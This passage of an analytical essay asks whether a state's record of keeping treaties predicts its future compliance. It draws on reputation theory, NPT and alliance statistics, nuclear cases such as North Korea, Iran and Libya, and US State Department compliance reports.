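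The second condition implies that a breach should worry some partners more than others. When a small Haitian force turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince, a US policymaker reportedly called it a blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone rushed to reassure Germany, because German officials would never have thought that Washington valued the two commitments equally. A small ally that mattered about as much to Washington as Haiti did would have had more reason to worry.

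Governments sometimes punish a breach in an unrelated field, as when Iraq faced sanctions for violating its agreement with the UN on weapons inspections. Downs and Jones argue that the states behind such sanctions are trying to force a change of policy, and that the sanctions are not evidence of a single reputation, because these states are not predicting that the violator will also default on its loans. They cut cooperation where the loss will hurt the violator most, whereas states worried about reliability would cut it where another breach would do the most harm to themselves.

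Blandford argues that breaches of security agreements have wider effects, because other states may take one as a sign that the violator is dangerous and respond by arming, allying against it or refusing informal cooperation. Breaking a treaty on one kind of weapon can also raise doubts about treaties on others, because a government preparing for war has a reason to break several at once. In Downs and Jones's terms, the treaties share a source of cost, since any useful weapon becomes harder to give up as war approaches.

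Applying the two conditions takes a lot of information. Observers have to estimate what each agreement is worth to the other state and what makes it burdensome to keep, often from compliance data that the state itself reported. They would have very little history to work from for an agreement on a new technology such as AI.

### Keeping promises until the stakes rise

A clean record can also mislead. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a relationship in which one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other party can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so even a party that plans to cheat later has a reason to behave well for a while. In the version Downs and Jones describe, the gain from cheating varies from round to round, so a player can build a good reputation when cheating would bring little and exploit it when cheating would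 bring a lot.

Suppose a state joins one small treaty a year for five years and could gain 2 units by cheating on any of them. If it cheats, nobody will sign another agreement with it. In the sixth year it expects to join a major agreement, on which cheating would bring 50. At a discount factor of 0.95, that future gain is worth about 39 in the first year, far more than 2. The state therefore keeps all five small treaties and breaks the major one. (These figures are invented.)

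A dishonest state may keep small treaties so that others will trust it with a major one that it plans to break. Just before the major agreement, it has the same record as a state that would never cheat. An analyst who at first thought the two kinds of state equally likely should still think so, because both were certain to keep the small treaties. Their partners, meanwhile, may have become less careful. Compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence anyway, and this motive for complying makes it weaker.

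Few governments can plan six years ahead for an agreement that nobody has yet negotiated, so deliberate schemes of this kind may be rare. But the inference can fail even without a scheme. A government may sincerely intend to keep its word, then change its mind once cheating is worth 50, a gain that was never available under the small treaties.

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied a similar problem with double agents, broken codes and other means of surprise, which a government risks exposing whenever it uses them. He used the example of a dice game in which waiting for a better roll costs money. The best rule is to accept a three or higher, which earns $8.25 on average, compared with $7 for accepting any roll and a $3 loss for holding out for a six. Similarly, a government should save a deception until the stakes pass some threshold. Axelrod warns that leaders may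 therefore be overconfident in predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. He suggests dividing a treaty into stages with roughly equal stakes, so that neither side has an unusually good moment to break it.

A clean record is better evidence if it includes a hard test. Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022), in *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, model an actor that can keep up a burdensome practice or abandon it for good. A strong actor always continues, while a weak one is tempted to quit when conditions get worse. For example, an oil company may have to decide whether to keep its green investments when oil prices fall. In the model, the reputation of an actor that has not quit depends only on how it was viewed at the start and the worst conditions it has come through, so years of good behaviour in easier conditions add nothing.

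If treaties work in a similar way, an analyst should look for the time when compliance was hardest for the state and give little weight to how long it has been a member. In this model, however, everyone can see the conditions and whether the actor has quit. A state that secretly broke an arms treaty under pressure would appear to have kept it.

### The state, the government or the leader

A treaty binds a state, but the government in power decides whether to keep it. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, argues that governments do not bear all the consequences of damaging their state's reputation, because they expect to be out of power before many of those consequences arrive. An American president may care less about the country's reputation in an election year than in the first year of a term, and a dictator facing an uprising may hardly care about it at all.

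How far a breach should count against the next government depends on what caused it. Brewster's example is George W. Bush's administration, which many commentators accused of damaging the country's reputation by violating the Geneva Conventions at Guantánamo Bay. If the cause was that administration's own view of acceptable policy, electing a different administration would repair most of the damage. If the cause was the range of policies that American voters would support, repair would take several elections. If the cause was the freedom that the American system gives any president in wartime, the bad reputation might last until the system changed.

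A breach in one field can even suggest better compliance in another. Brewster imagines a Green Party coming to power. The new government might be less likely than its predecessor to keep a trade agreement that restricts environmental regulation, but more likely to keep environmental treaties.

Turnover matters less where the same people stay in charge. Blandford noted in 2011 that the real decision-makers in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had remained essentially the same for a long time. Where leaders do change, other states can aim their response at the leader who cheated. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models a policy of refusing to cooperate until that leader leaves office. In the model, citizens remove the leader if doing so is easy enough.

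Experiments suggest that people attach reputations to both countries and leaders, although the main experiments concern resolve (the willingness to stand firm in a crisis), not treaty compliance. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, gave 1,804 Americans a scenario about a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries. On average, participants put the chance that one country would stand firm at 80% if it had done so in earlier crises and 35% if it had backed down. Among participants told that the leader had complete control of foreign policy, past conduct made a difference of 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office and 28 points, more than half as much, if a new one had taken over.

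In a second experiment, which used a detailed scenario about the United States and Iran, past firmness raised the estimate from 32% to 66%. Having the same leader added less than in the first experiment, with 11 points for an influential leader and 5 for one with little influence. Both experiments measured what members of the public infer, so they cannot show whether the inference is correct.

Leaders' reputations are easiest to change early in their time in office, when others know little about them, according to research by the political scientist Danielle Lupton that the security studies forum RJISSF reviewed. Conduct outside foreign policy can also shape these reputations. In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022) found that a leader's violent suppression of protests made people expect the leader to be firmer in a future international crisis.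 They argue that a domestic choice is informative when its costs resemble those of war and when the issue matters greatly to the leader. The first condition is similar to Downs and Jones's requirement that two agreements share sources of cost. The second is a reason to give more weight to what leaders do when the stakes are high, because they are then less likely to be acting for show.

Mercer (1996) is much more sceptical, concluding in *Reputation and international politics* that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He argues that a reputation forms only when observers explain an action by the other side's character, which they don't do when they wanted the action. An adversary that backs down therefore doesn't gain a reputation for weakness. Mercer was writing about resolve, not treaty compliance. But if governments judge compliance in the same way, they will blame a rival's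 violations on its character and attribute its compliance to inspections or convenience, so it could keep treaties for decades without earning their trust.

### Guzman's reply

Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, accepts that a state may have different reputations in different areas but argues that reputation still matters. Suppose the United States wants many more trade deals and has little interest in environmental ones. If its reputation in trade depends only on how it behaves in trade, each trade breach damages that reputation more than it would if other conduct also counted. The United States then has a stronger reason to keep its trade agreements and a weaker one to keep its environmental agreements.

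This is a good defence of reputation as a motive for compliance, but it does not help a forecaster predict a state's conduct in one field from its record in another. The more separate the reputations are, the less a breach of a trade agreement reveals about whether the state will keep an environmental one. Guzman considers complete separation implausible, however. In a later book, which Brewster quotes, he compares the effects of a breach to ripples on a lake, strongest at the point of impact and weaker farther away.

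His own model also limits what a breach can reveal within a single field. Other states expect a state with a good reputation to comply up to a higher cost than one with a bad reputation. If those limits are 30 and 10, both kinds of state will comply when compliance costs 5 and neither will when it costs 50, so their conduct tells them apart only when the cost is between 10 and 30. Iceland would gain no credit for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. Nor does a state lose credit for neglecting an environmental treaty because a civil war has made parts of the country unsafe for its officials. An analyst reading a compliance record should therefore ask whether well-informed observers at the time would have expected each outcome.

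Brewster objects that Guzman's theory is too loose to test. In 2002 the Bush administration broke World Trade Organization rules by raising steel tariffs. This could be read broadly, as a sign that the United States might disregard any international agreement, or narrowly, as a sign only that it would protect politically sensitive industries. If a theory allows both readings, no later event can count against it. Downs and Jones's account has the same weakness unless the analyst decides which treaties are hard to keep for the same reasons before seeing which ones the state breaks.

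Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, notes that opinion is divided on whether leaving a treaty affects cooperation at all. Using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, Schmidt found that a state's fellow members ratify fewer agreements with it after it leaves. Governments' reactions vary markedly, even though a public withdrawal gives them all the same information about the state's reliability. Schmidt explains this variation by the harm that withdrawal does to relations with the remaining members. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, argues that this harm also hinders negotiations in other fields. A withdrawal can therefore make later agreements harder to reach, whether or not the state that left would have kept them.

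## Statistical studies: nuclear programmes and alliance promises

Few researchers have tested statistically whether a state that breaks one agreement is more likely than other states to break the next. A direct test would follow many states through a series of agreements, record every breach, and check whether knowing about earlier breaches made forecasts of later ones more accurate than a baseline. Nobody seems to have published such a test for arms control. One reason is that serious violations are rare and often secret, and most states have never had both the motive and the means to commit one.

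Instead, some researchers have studied how the combined conduct of a treaty's members affects each member. Others have studied how states treat a violator. The American political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow, for instance, has studied how states pressure cheating members of security agreements. Such work shows what other governments thought of a violator, but not whether it cheated again.

### How members respond to each other's violations

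In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow tested whether members of the NPT become more likely to seek nuclear weapons when other members do. He reasoned that each state gives up the bomb on condition that enough others do the same. When the UN Secretary-General asked governments in 1962 what it would take for them to renounce nuclear weapons, most of the 62 that replied said their neighbours would have to renounce them too.

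Kaplow's data cover every NPT member except the five recognised nuclear powers from 1968 to 2010, which gives 5,662 country-years in the basic model. He counts a state as a violator only if it had a nuclear weapons programme, and ignores lesser breaches such as late paperwork. He compares each state's conduct with the change in the number of violators over the previous three years.

The model is a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor adds to the logarithm of the odds that a state has a programme. The coefficient on the three-year change is 0.697. Since e^0.697 is about 2.0, each additional violator roughly doubles the odds, with a margin of error from about 1.5 to 2.7 times. The coefficient changes little, to 0.735 or 0.640, when Kaplow controls for factors such as wealth, recent wars, a rival's nuclear programme and an alliance with a nuclear power.

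Doubling the odds makes little difference to most members. It raises a 1% chance of having a programme to about 2%, but a 30% chance to 46%.

The effect also depends on how widely the treaty's members are inspected, rather than on inspections in the state itself. Kaplow used the share of all members that had a full inspection agreement in force that year, leaving out states exempt from most checks because they had little nuclear material. When this share was low, other members' violations had no significant effect. His coefficients imply that one more violator multiplies the odds by about 1.8 when 25% of members have such agreements, and by about 4.5 when 40% do. Kaplow's explanation is that members learn little from a treaty's record if nobody can discover violations. But inspections generally became more widespread over the period, so the result may partly reflect other changes during those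 years.

These figures come from an early version of the study. The 2022 article that followed covers the same years and reports an effect in the same direction, according to Kaplow's summary in *Research*, an annotated list of his work.

The large number of observations makes the result look firmer than it is. The change in the number of violators is the same for every state in a given year, so the study is in effect comparing 43 years. Kaplow's correction for repeated observations of the same country does not solve this problem. From his description, the count also seems to include the state whose conduct he is trying to explain. If so, a state that started a programme would itself make the trend look worse.

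He did repeat the analysis using only violators outside the state's own region, which removes the second problem, and the effect remained. This also makes it less likely that states were simply reacting to a dangerous neighbour. Another check compared NPT members with states outside the treaty, because a general fear of other countries' bombs should have affected both groups alike. Members were over 25 percentage points more likely than non-members to seek weapons when violations were rising, and about 10 points less likely when violations were falling.

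States can react only to violations they know about. Kaplow therefore repeated the analysis assuming that governments without a nuclear-armed ally did not notice a programme during its first five years, and the result held.

Japan shows how the process might work. It is the main historical example in *Compliance*, a chapter of Kaplow's (2022) book on the NPT. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, secret Japanese commissions studied the nuclear option into the early 1970s, and officials warned the United States that more tests by India or others could push Japan towards its own bomb. Japan ratified the NPT in 1976. When its defence officials reconsidered the question in 1994–95, they cited the harm from a breakdown of the treaty system as one of the disadvantages of going nuclear. Japan had no violations on its record at either time, so nobody could have told from its record that it was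 wavering.

Kaplow's models do include each state's own history, measured as the number of years it has had a nuclear programme or gone without one. He added these counts so that this history would not distort his other estimates, and he does not report their effect. Even if he did, the counts might show mainly that nuclear programmes take years, so a state with one this year will probably have one next year. That finding would bear only on the same-treaty claim.

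### Programmes begun, ended and begun again

Kaplow also lists when each programme began and ended, which allows a rough direct count. Besides the five recognised nuclear powers, 16 states had a nuclear weapons programme at some time between 1968 and 2010, and nine of them were NPT members while they had it. Twelve of the 16 ended a programme during those years, and only one of the twelve, Iran, is listed as starting another.

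On these figures, a state that had given up a programme was no more likely to start one than a state picked at random, since one in twelve and 16 of the world's 190 or so states are both about 8%. But the result depends on which states count as repeaters. Taiwan resumed secret work in the 1980s, and American pressure closed the programme in 1988 after a scientist who was informing the CIA defected. Yugoslavia had a programme that began in the 1950s, before the one on Kaplow's list. If both are included, the figure rises to three in twelve, or 25%.

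Even 25% would not prove that the first programme made the second more likely, because most of the 190 states could not have built a bomb or had no reason to want one. The right comparison is with states that had similar enemies and industries but no earlier programme, and there are too few of those for a reliable estimate.

Some of the dates are also doubtful. Kaplow's list has Iraq's programme ending in the 2000s, alongside those of Libya and Syria, but the American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that it had ended in 1991. Before the invasion, the United States wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, which was easy to believe because Iraq had a long record of concealment.

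### North Korea and Iran

North Korea is the clearest case of persistent noncompliance. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, it promised to freeze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze held for eight years under IAEA monitoring. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, the other main route to a bomb. The deal collapsed when the United States confronted it about this in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

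*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* defends the treaty's performance up to 2003 because inspections exposed the violations, which allowed the UN and individual governments to respond. The freeze is more useful for forecasting because it shows the same government, in the same years, keeping the commitment that inspectors could check while pursuing a bomb by a route they couldn't. An analyst who relied on the government's record in 1994 would have been right to expect cheating but could have been badly wrong about where it would happen.

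On Kaplow's list, Iran under the shah began a nuclear programme that ended in the 1970s, and the Islamic Republic began another in the 1980s, the decade of its war with Iraq. The two governments had very little in common, which suggests that Iran's situation explains the programmes better than the character of either government.

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and IAEA reports from 2003 onwards described much of Iran's hidden nuclear programme. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), credits inspections with helping to expose the programme. Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping the main limits.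 The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. Iran had hidden nuclear work for nearly two decades, yet it kept to a demanding political agreement for more than three years, including a year after the United States left.

In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations, because it had not properly explained nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites later that month. At the time, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions in September 2025. A year later, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites.

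Supporters of a new deal can point to Iran's conduct from 2016 to 2019, and opponents can point to its earlier concealment and the unexplained material since. Neither period closely matches the present, because the bombing may have given Iran a stronger reason to want a deterrent and inspectors now know much less about its uranium than they did under the 2015 deal.

### States that gave up their programmes

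South Korea and Taiwan both ended nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s under pressure from the United States. They depended on it for their defence, so it could make the disadvantages of a bomb outweigh the benefits. Neither fully complied with non-proliferation rules afterwards. Taiwan made a second attempt at a weapons programme, and South Korea admitted to the IAEA in 2004 that its scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. But South Korea did not return to a full weapons programme.

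South Africa built six nuclear bombs. It had not yet joined the NPT, so this was not a violation and would not have appeared in its compliance record. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after taking office in 1989. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the government wanted to end the country's isolation. South Africa dismantled the bombs, joined the NPT in 1991 and disclosed the programme in 1993.

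Libya, by contrast, cheated as an NPT member for nearly three decades. Kaplow dates its programme from 1970 to 2003, all under Muammar Gaddafi. Libya bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In December 2003 Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up the programme, and it let American, British and IAEA teams remove or inspect the equipment. Sanctions had hurt the economy, and Western governments had intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts two months earlier. Kaplow notes that some analysts also think Gaddafi feared an American attack like the one on Iraq.

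A forecast based on Libya's record would have been right every year until 2003, then wrong just when an agreement became possible. A forecast based on who governed Libya would also have missed the change. South Africa had a new president, but its security had also improved, so it is unclear which mattered more. In Libya, South Korea and Taiwan, pressure from other states seems to have mattered more than any change in the state's character. Six well-known cases cannot establish how often states give up nuclear programmes, but they disprove the idea that a state that has once sought a bomb will always seek one.

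### Does the treaty restrain its members?

An NPT member may have a clean record because it never wanted a bomb, or because the treaty kept it from building one. In the second case, its record partly reflects the treaty's inspections and penalties, and the same state might behave worse under an agreement without them.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these explanations in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes their method and results. Of 13 earlier studies they reviewed, six found that NPT membership was associated with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. A simple comparison of members with non-members is misleading, because states that don't want nuclear weapons have little reason to stay out of the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore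 estimated how likely each country was to have ratified it in each year, and paired members with non-members that were very similar on this and other measures.

In the matched sample, states outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members. If the matching accounted for other relevant differences between the two groups, membership cut the chance by more than four-fifths.

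CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can settle the question. Two countries may look alike in the data though only one secretly wants a bomb, and a government with such ambitions has good reason to hide them. A government may also join the treaty sincerely and be replaced by one that regrets it but can't expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden difference between countries would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result.

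Political scientists had already had a similar argument about International Monetary Fund rules. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments were less likely to restrict payments for ordinary trade if they had accepted Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement, which forbids such restrictions. She concluded that the legal commitment restrained them. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that governments tended to sign once they were already able and willing to comply, and that the treaty therefore screened for states that would have behaved well anyway. When she allowed for the reasons states signed, the treaty's own effect was much smaller.

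Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year, using a matching method like the one Fuhrmann and Lupu later used, and still found that the commitment made a difference. The dispute is partly about how to handle differences that researchers haven't measured. Matching can't adjust for them, and von Stein's method is meant to, but it relies on assumptions about them that nobody can fully check.

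Both answers limit what a forecaster can learn from a clean record. If treaties mainly screen states, the record reveals something about the state, but its decision to join had already shown much of that. If treaties mainly constrain states, the record is a poor guide to conduct under weaker terms. Taking Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures at face value, a typical member that moved to an agreement with no inspectors and no penalties might come to resemble the 6.65% group more than the 1.14% group.

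### Alliances: promises that wars put to the test

Researchers have better data on alliances because, when a war covered by a treaty breaks out, everyone can see whether an ally does what the treaty requires.

Estimates of how often allies keep their promises depend heavily on what counts as a breach. In 1980, Alan Sabrosky found that allies fought beside each other in only 27% of cases. In 2000, Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell checked the treaty texts and found that states had kept their promises about 75% of the time. Many alliances covered only certain enemies or regions, or required an ally only to stay neutral, so an ally that stayed out of a war had often broken no promise.

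In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds examined what distinguished the 25% of cases in which states broke their alliance promises. She reasoned that governments rarely sign alliances they expect to break, so a breach usually means something has changed since they signed. States were more likely to break their word if their power or political institutions had changed in that time. Major powers and non-democracies were also less reliable, which Leeds attributes to the less serious consequences they face for a breach. An analyst can check all of these factors without knowing whether the state broke an earlier alliance.

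Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann counted the cases again in 2018 with newer data. They found that states had honoured about two-thirds of their commitments in wars before 1945, but only about a fifth between 1945 and 2003. The decline does not necessarily mean that governments became less honest, because attackers prefer victims whose allies look unlikely to fight, so the most dependable alliances may never be tested. But an analyst who started from 75% would make very different forecasts from one who started from about 20%, even before looking at a particular state's record.

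Other governments do seem to consider such records. Mark Crescenzi and three colleagues found in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012) that states with a history of honouring alliances were more likely to gain new ones. This makes repeat offending harder to study, because a state that nobody will ally with cannot break another alliance. The violators that do find new partners may be those that had a good excuse for their earlier breach or that accept stricter terms.

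Brad LeVeck and Neil Narang argue in *How International Reputation Matters* (2017) that what a past violation reveals about a state depends on the circumstances. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an analyst thinks a state is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If 85% of reliable states and 95% of unreliable ones would abandon an ally in a hopeless war, seeing the state do so raises the chance that it is unreliable only from 50% to 53%. If 5% of reliable states and 40% of unreliable ones would abandon an ally they could easily help, seeing the state do so raises that chance from 50% to 89%. A dataset that records both cases simply as violations will make past conduct look less informative than it can be.

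### Applying the alliance findings to arms control

The alliance percentages do not apply to arms treaties. An alliance requires a state to take demanding, visible action in a rare emergency, while an arms treaty usually requires it to refrain from something every day, often where nobody can see. Researchers will therefore find nearly all broken alliance promises but miss more violations of arms treaties.

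The penalty that Crescenzi and his colleagues found also works differently between rivals. A government looking for an ally can pass over a state with a bad record. But a government that wants to limit Russian missiles has to negotiate with Russia, whatever Russia did under earlier treaties. It can still respond to a bad record by changing the terms, as some allies do. Michaela Mattes found in 2012 that alliance partners of similar strength are more likely to add safeguards against a breach if one of them has a history of violations.

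Leeds's finding about change since signing is the most useful for arms control, because military power and political institutions are fairly easy to observe even when a weapons programme is not. A shift in either during the life of a treaty is a reason to revise the forecast, though a state's conduct can also change under the same ruler, as Libya's did.

In a 2024 article, Kaplow built statistical models of nuclear proliferation, each based on a different span of years, and tested how well each model predicted proliferation in the other periods. He found that the causes of proliferation had changed since 1945, as the technology became easier to obtain and the NPT came into force. So even within the nuclear field, a model that fits the programmes of the 1970s may predict future ones poorly.

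## Government reports: what the official record shows and misses

Most arguments about a state's arms control record rely, directly or indirectly, on the U.S. State Department's yearly compliance report. The report covers nearly the whole field of arms control, while international inspectors report only on the treaties they monitor. But it is written by one government, which is judging its allies, its rivals and itself.

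### How the State Department makes its report

American law requires the president to send Congress a compliance report each year by 15 April. The U.S. State Department writes it, drawing mostly on evidence from the intelligence agencies and talks with other governments. The Director of National Intelligence must agree to the text, and the department also consults the defence and energy secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Officials compare the exact wording of an obligation with what they know about the state's conduct, including any explanation the state has offered.

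The public sees only part of the result. Secret and top secret annexes contain some of the findings as well as the evidence, and separate reports cover New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The latest edition came out in April 2025 and covers 2024. The department does not appear to have published one in 2026. A reorganisation in July 2025 merged the bureau that led the work with the nonproliferation bureau, according to *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, Senate testimony by the under secretary in charge, DiNanno (2026).

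Besides violations and compliance concerns, which apply to binding treaties, the report has matching grades for political commitments: non-adherence and an adherence concern. The main text of the 2025 edition makes these findings on four states:

| State | Breach found | Concern only |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Keeps an offensive biological weapons programme; withholds yearly data on its armed forces | Past nuclear tests without the notice that a 1974 treaty requires; secrecy at its test site |
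| China | None | Toxin research with possible military uses; no sign that it dismantled an old biological weapons programme; secrecy about nuclear testing |
| Iran | Does not cooperate with IAEA inspectors as the NPT requires | Biological research with both civilian and military uses |
| North Korea | Keeps an offensive biological weapons programme; breaks its IAEA safeguards obligations; ignores its nuclear pledges of 1994, 2005 and 2018 | None |

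The grades measure how sure the department is that a state breached an agreement, not how much the breach matters. Russia is breaking the Vienna Document, a non-binding European agreement on military openness, by not sending military data. Uzbekistan has sent no such data since 2003 and gets the same grade. The department offers Uzbekistan training and help, but says Russia must first end its invasion of Ukraine. Anyone who only counts the findings will treat the two cases as equal.

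The department also defines a violation narrowly. In October 2024 Iran had 182 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. American officials saw no credible peaceful purpose for it, but enriching uranium does not in itself break the NPT. The department instead found Iran in violation for failing to explain uranium particles at two undeclared sites, to account for about 30 kg of natural uranium, and to hand over early designs for new nuclear plants. The stockpile was a better indication of how quickly Iran could build a bomb, but the department treated it only as context.

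A state can remain listed as violating a treaty after the government responsible has lost power. The US State Department still holds Syria in violation of the NPT over a secret reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, although Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. This makes legal sense because the obligation binds the state, but the finding is a poor guide to what the new government will do.

### Moscow from 1984 to 2020

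The reports began in 1984, and the early ones dealt only with Soviet violations. Ford (2020) reviewed the whole series in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* while serving as an assistant secretary of state in the first Trump administration. He argues that Moscow complies less when it sees the United States as an adversary and more when relations improve.

By 1985 American officials were alleging nine Soviet violations. The 1990 report noted "an encouraging change". The Soviet Union had admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation, after Washington warned that it would sign no new strategic arms agreement until the matter was settled. Moscow had also agreed to exchange data on chemical weapons and to give notice of missile launches and major exercises. Relations worsened again in the 2000s, and in later reports Washington accused Russia of breaking agreements on missiles, chemical weapons,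 conventional forces and observation flights.

If Ford is right, the record is less useful for forecasting than its length suggests. Anyone forecasting Russia's conduct today would already account for its hostility to the United States, so the old violations would improve the forecast only if Russia cheats more than an equally hostile state with fewer past violations.

Ford's own material also contains an awkward exception. Through 2020, the reports consistently found that Russia was complying with its strategic nuclear treaties, including New START, even while it was building a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Inspectors could check Russia's strategic weapons, and Russia wanted the limits on American ones. Russia's interests in each treaty and the chance of getting caught explain this difference better than the general state of relations does.

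The department's findings can also change when a state's conduct may not have. In 2005 the department judged that Russia still had an offensive biological weapons programme. In 2010 it saw no indication that Russia's research at the time broke the convention, though it could not tell whether Russia had dealt with what it inherited from the Soviet programme. In its 2025 report it again found an offensive programme and added that Russia had absorbed the Soviet one without dismantling it. If that is correct, the programme existed throughout and the department missed it in 2010. American officials may also be readier to allege violations when relations are bad, which would produce some of Ford's pattern even if Russian conduct stayed the same.

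Russia's habit of suspending agreements does look useful for forecasting. Russia announced that it was "suspending" the CFE Treaty in 2007, an agreement on disposing of surplus plutonium in 2016, and New START in 2023. Each time, the United States held that the suspension had no legal effect. The United States has also suspended treaties, the INF Treaty in February 2019 and the CFE Treaty in December 2023, although it argued that Russia's conduct gave it the legal right. Drafters of the next agreement between the two countries could reasonably expect another suspension and write rules for it.

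### China

Much of the Chinese conduct that alarmed other governments came before China had promised not to do such things. It apparently gave Pakistan a nuclear bomb design in the early 1980s, and the design that Libya later bought from A. Q. Khan's network seems to have been Chinese. It sold ballistic missiles to Saudi Arabia later that decade. China joined the NPT only in 1992, and no treaty banned the missile sale, so neither transfer counts as a violation.

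After 1992, China had more commitments to keep. In 1994–95 a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, a part for uranium centrifuges, to a Pakistani laboratory that the IAEA did not inspect. Under American pressure, China promised in May 1996 not to assist uninspected nuclear facilities. In 1997 it issued nuclear export controls and agreed to start no new nuclear projects with Iran, and in 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules.

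China's conduct on missiles improved less steadily. The United States imposed sanctions in 1991 over missile technology for Pakistan, and China agreed the next year to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary group of exporting states. In 1993 the United States imposed sanctions again over the same trade. China made a broader promise in 2000 not to help other countries build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and it published export controls in 2002. Over time the transfers shifted from whole missiles towards parts and materials, but they did not stop. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that in 2021 the United States sanctioned three entities in China for supplying goods and technology that could help the missile programmes of Iran, North Korea and Syria.

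Outsiders often can't tell whether Beijing approved such sales or failed to stop them. A managerialist would suggest helping China with export controls, while someone from the enforcement school would ask why a state with such tight control over its companies struggles to control these ones. China's later exports were more restrained than its record up to 1990 suggested, but less restrained than it promised in 2000. The 2025 report makes no finding on China's missile exports and doesn't explain why, so the omission is weak evidence that they have ended.

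The department believes that China ran an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, so if this is right, it spent several years in violation. It has filed the convention's voluntary declarations every year since 1989 but has never mentioned the programme in them. Its record of filing on time is therefore little help in judging whether the programme has ended.

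In the newest charge, made in February 2026, DiNanno accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and using "decoupling" to muffle the blast so that seismic sensors would pick up less of it, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). China's ambassador to the UN disarmament conference in Geneva called the charge unfounded and "merely a pretext" for the United States to resume its own tests, Newsday reported. China has signed but not ratified the treaty banning all nuclear tests, and in the American report the department assesses China's testing against a voluntary moratorium, so it would class a test as non-adherence.

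### The United States

The department also assesses the United States, and for 2024 it found the country in compliance with all its obligations. It says that when another state formally raises a legitimate concern, American officials review the matter "to confirm that all actions were in compliance". Outside inspectors check that conclusion only where a treaty provides for them. The OPCW, for instance, verified the destruction of the American chemical stockpile, which was completed eleven years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline.

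Other governments complain more about American withdrawals from treaties. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences against states such as North Korea, and it did not accuse Russia of a breach. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 over a Russian missile that the treaty banned. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, and blamed Russian restrictions on flights. It gave the required notice each time, so none of these withdrawals violated the treaty.

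The Iran nuclear deal is different because it was a political commitment with no exit clause. The United States failed to adhere to it by abandoning it while Iran was still keeping the main limits. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that the Trump administration withdrew from the deal and then violated it. The State Department's 2020 report spent seven pages on Iran's nuclear activities without mentioning the deal.

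Republican presidents made all four decisions, and no later administration has rejoined any of the agreements. Four cases are too few to prove much, but a government negotiating with Washington would probably learn more from the likely result of the next election than from the overall American compliance rate. It would also need to plan for the possibility that the agreement ends early.

### Judgements by an interested party

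The United States is a rival of Russia and China, and may want its reports on them to justify its own policy. The Federation of American Scientists made this objection to the 2020 edition, which appeared while the Trump administration was leaving treaties and hesitating to extend New START. In that edition, the State Department wrote that Russia had carried out experiments with a nuclear yield, but that it did not know how many, "if any", took place in 2019. Any evidence it had was in a classified annex.

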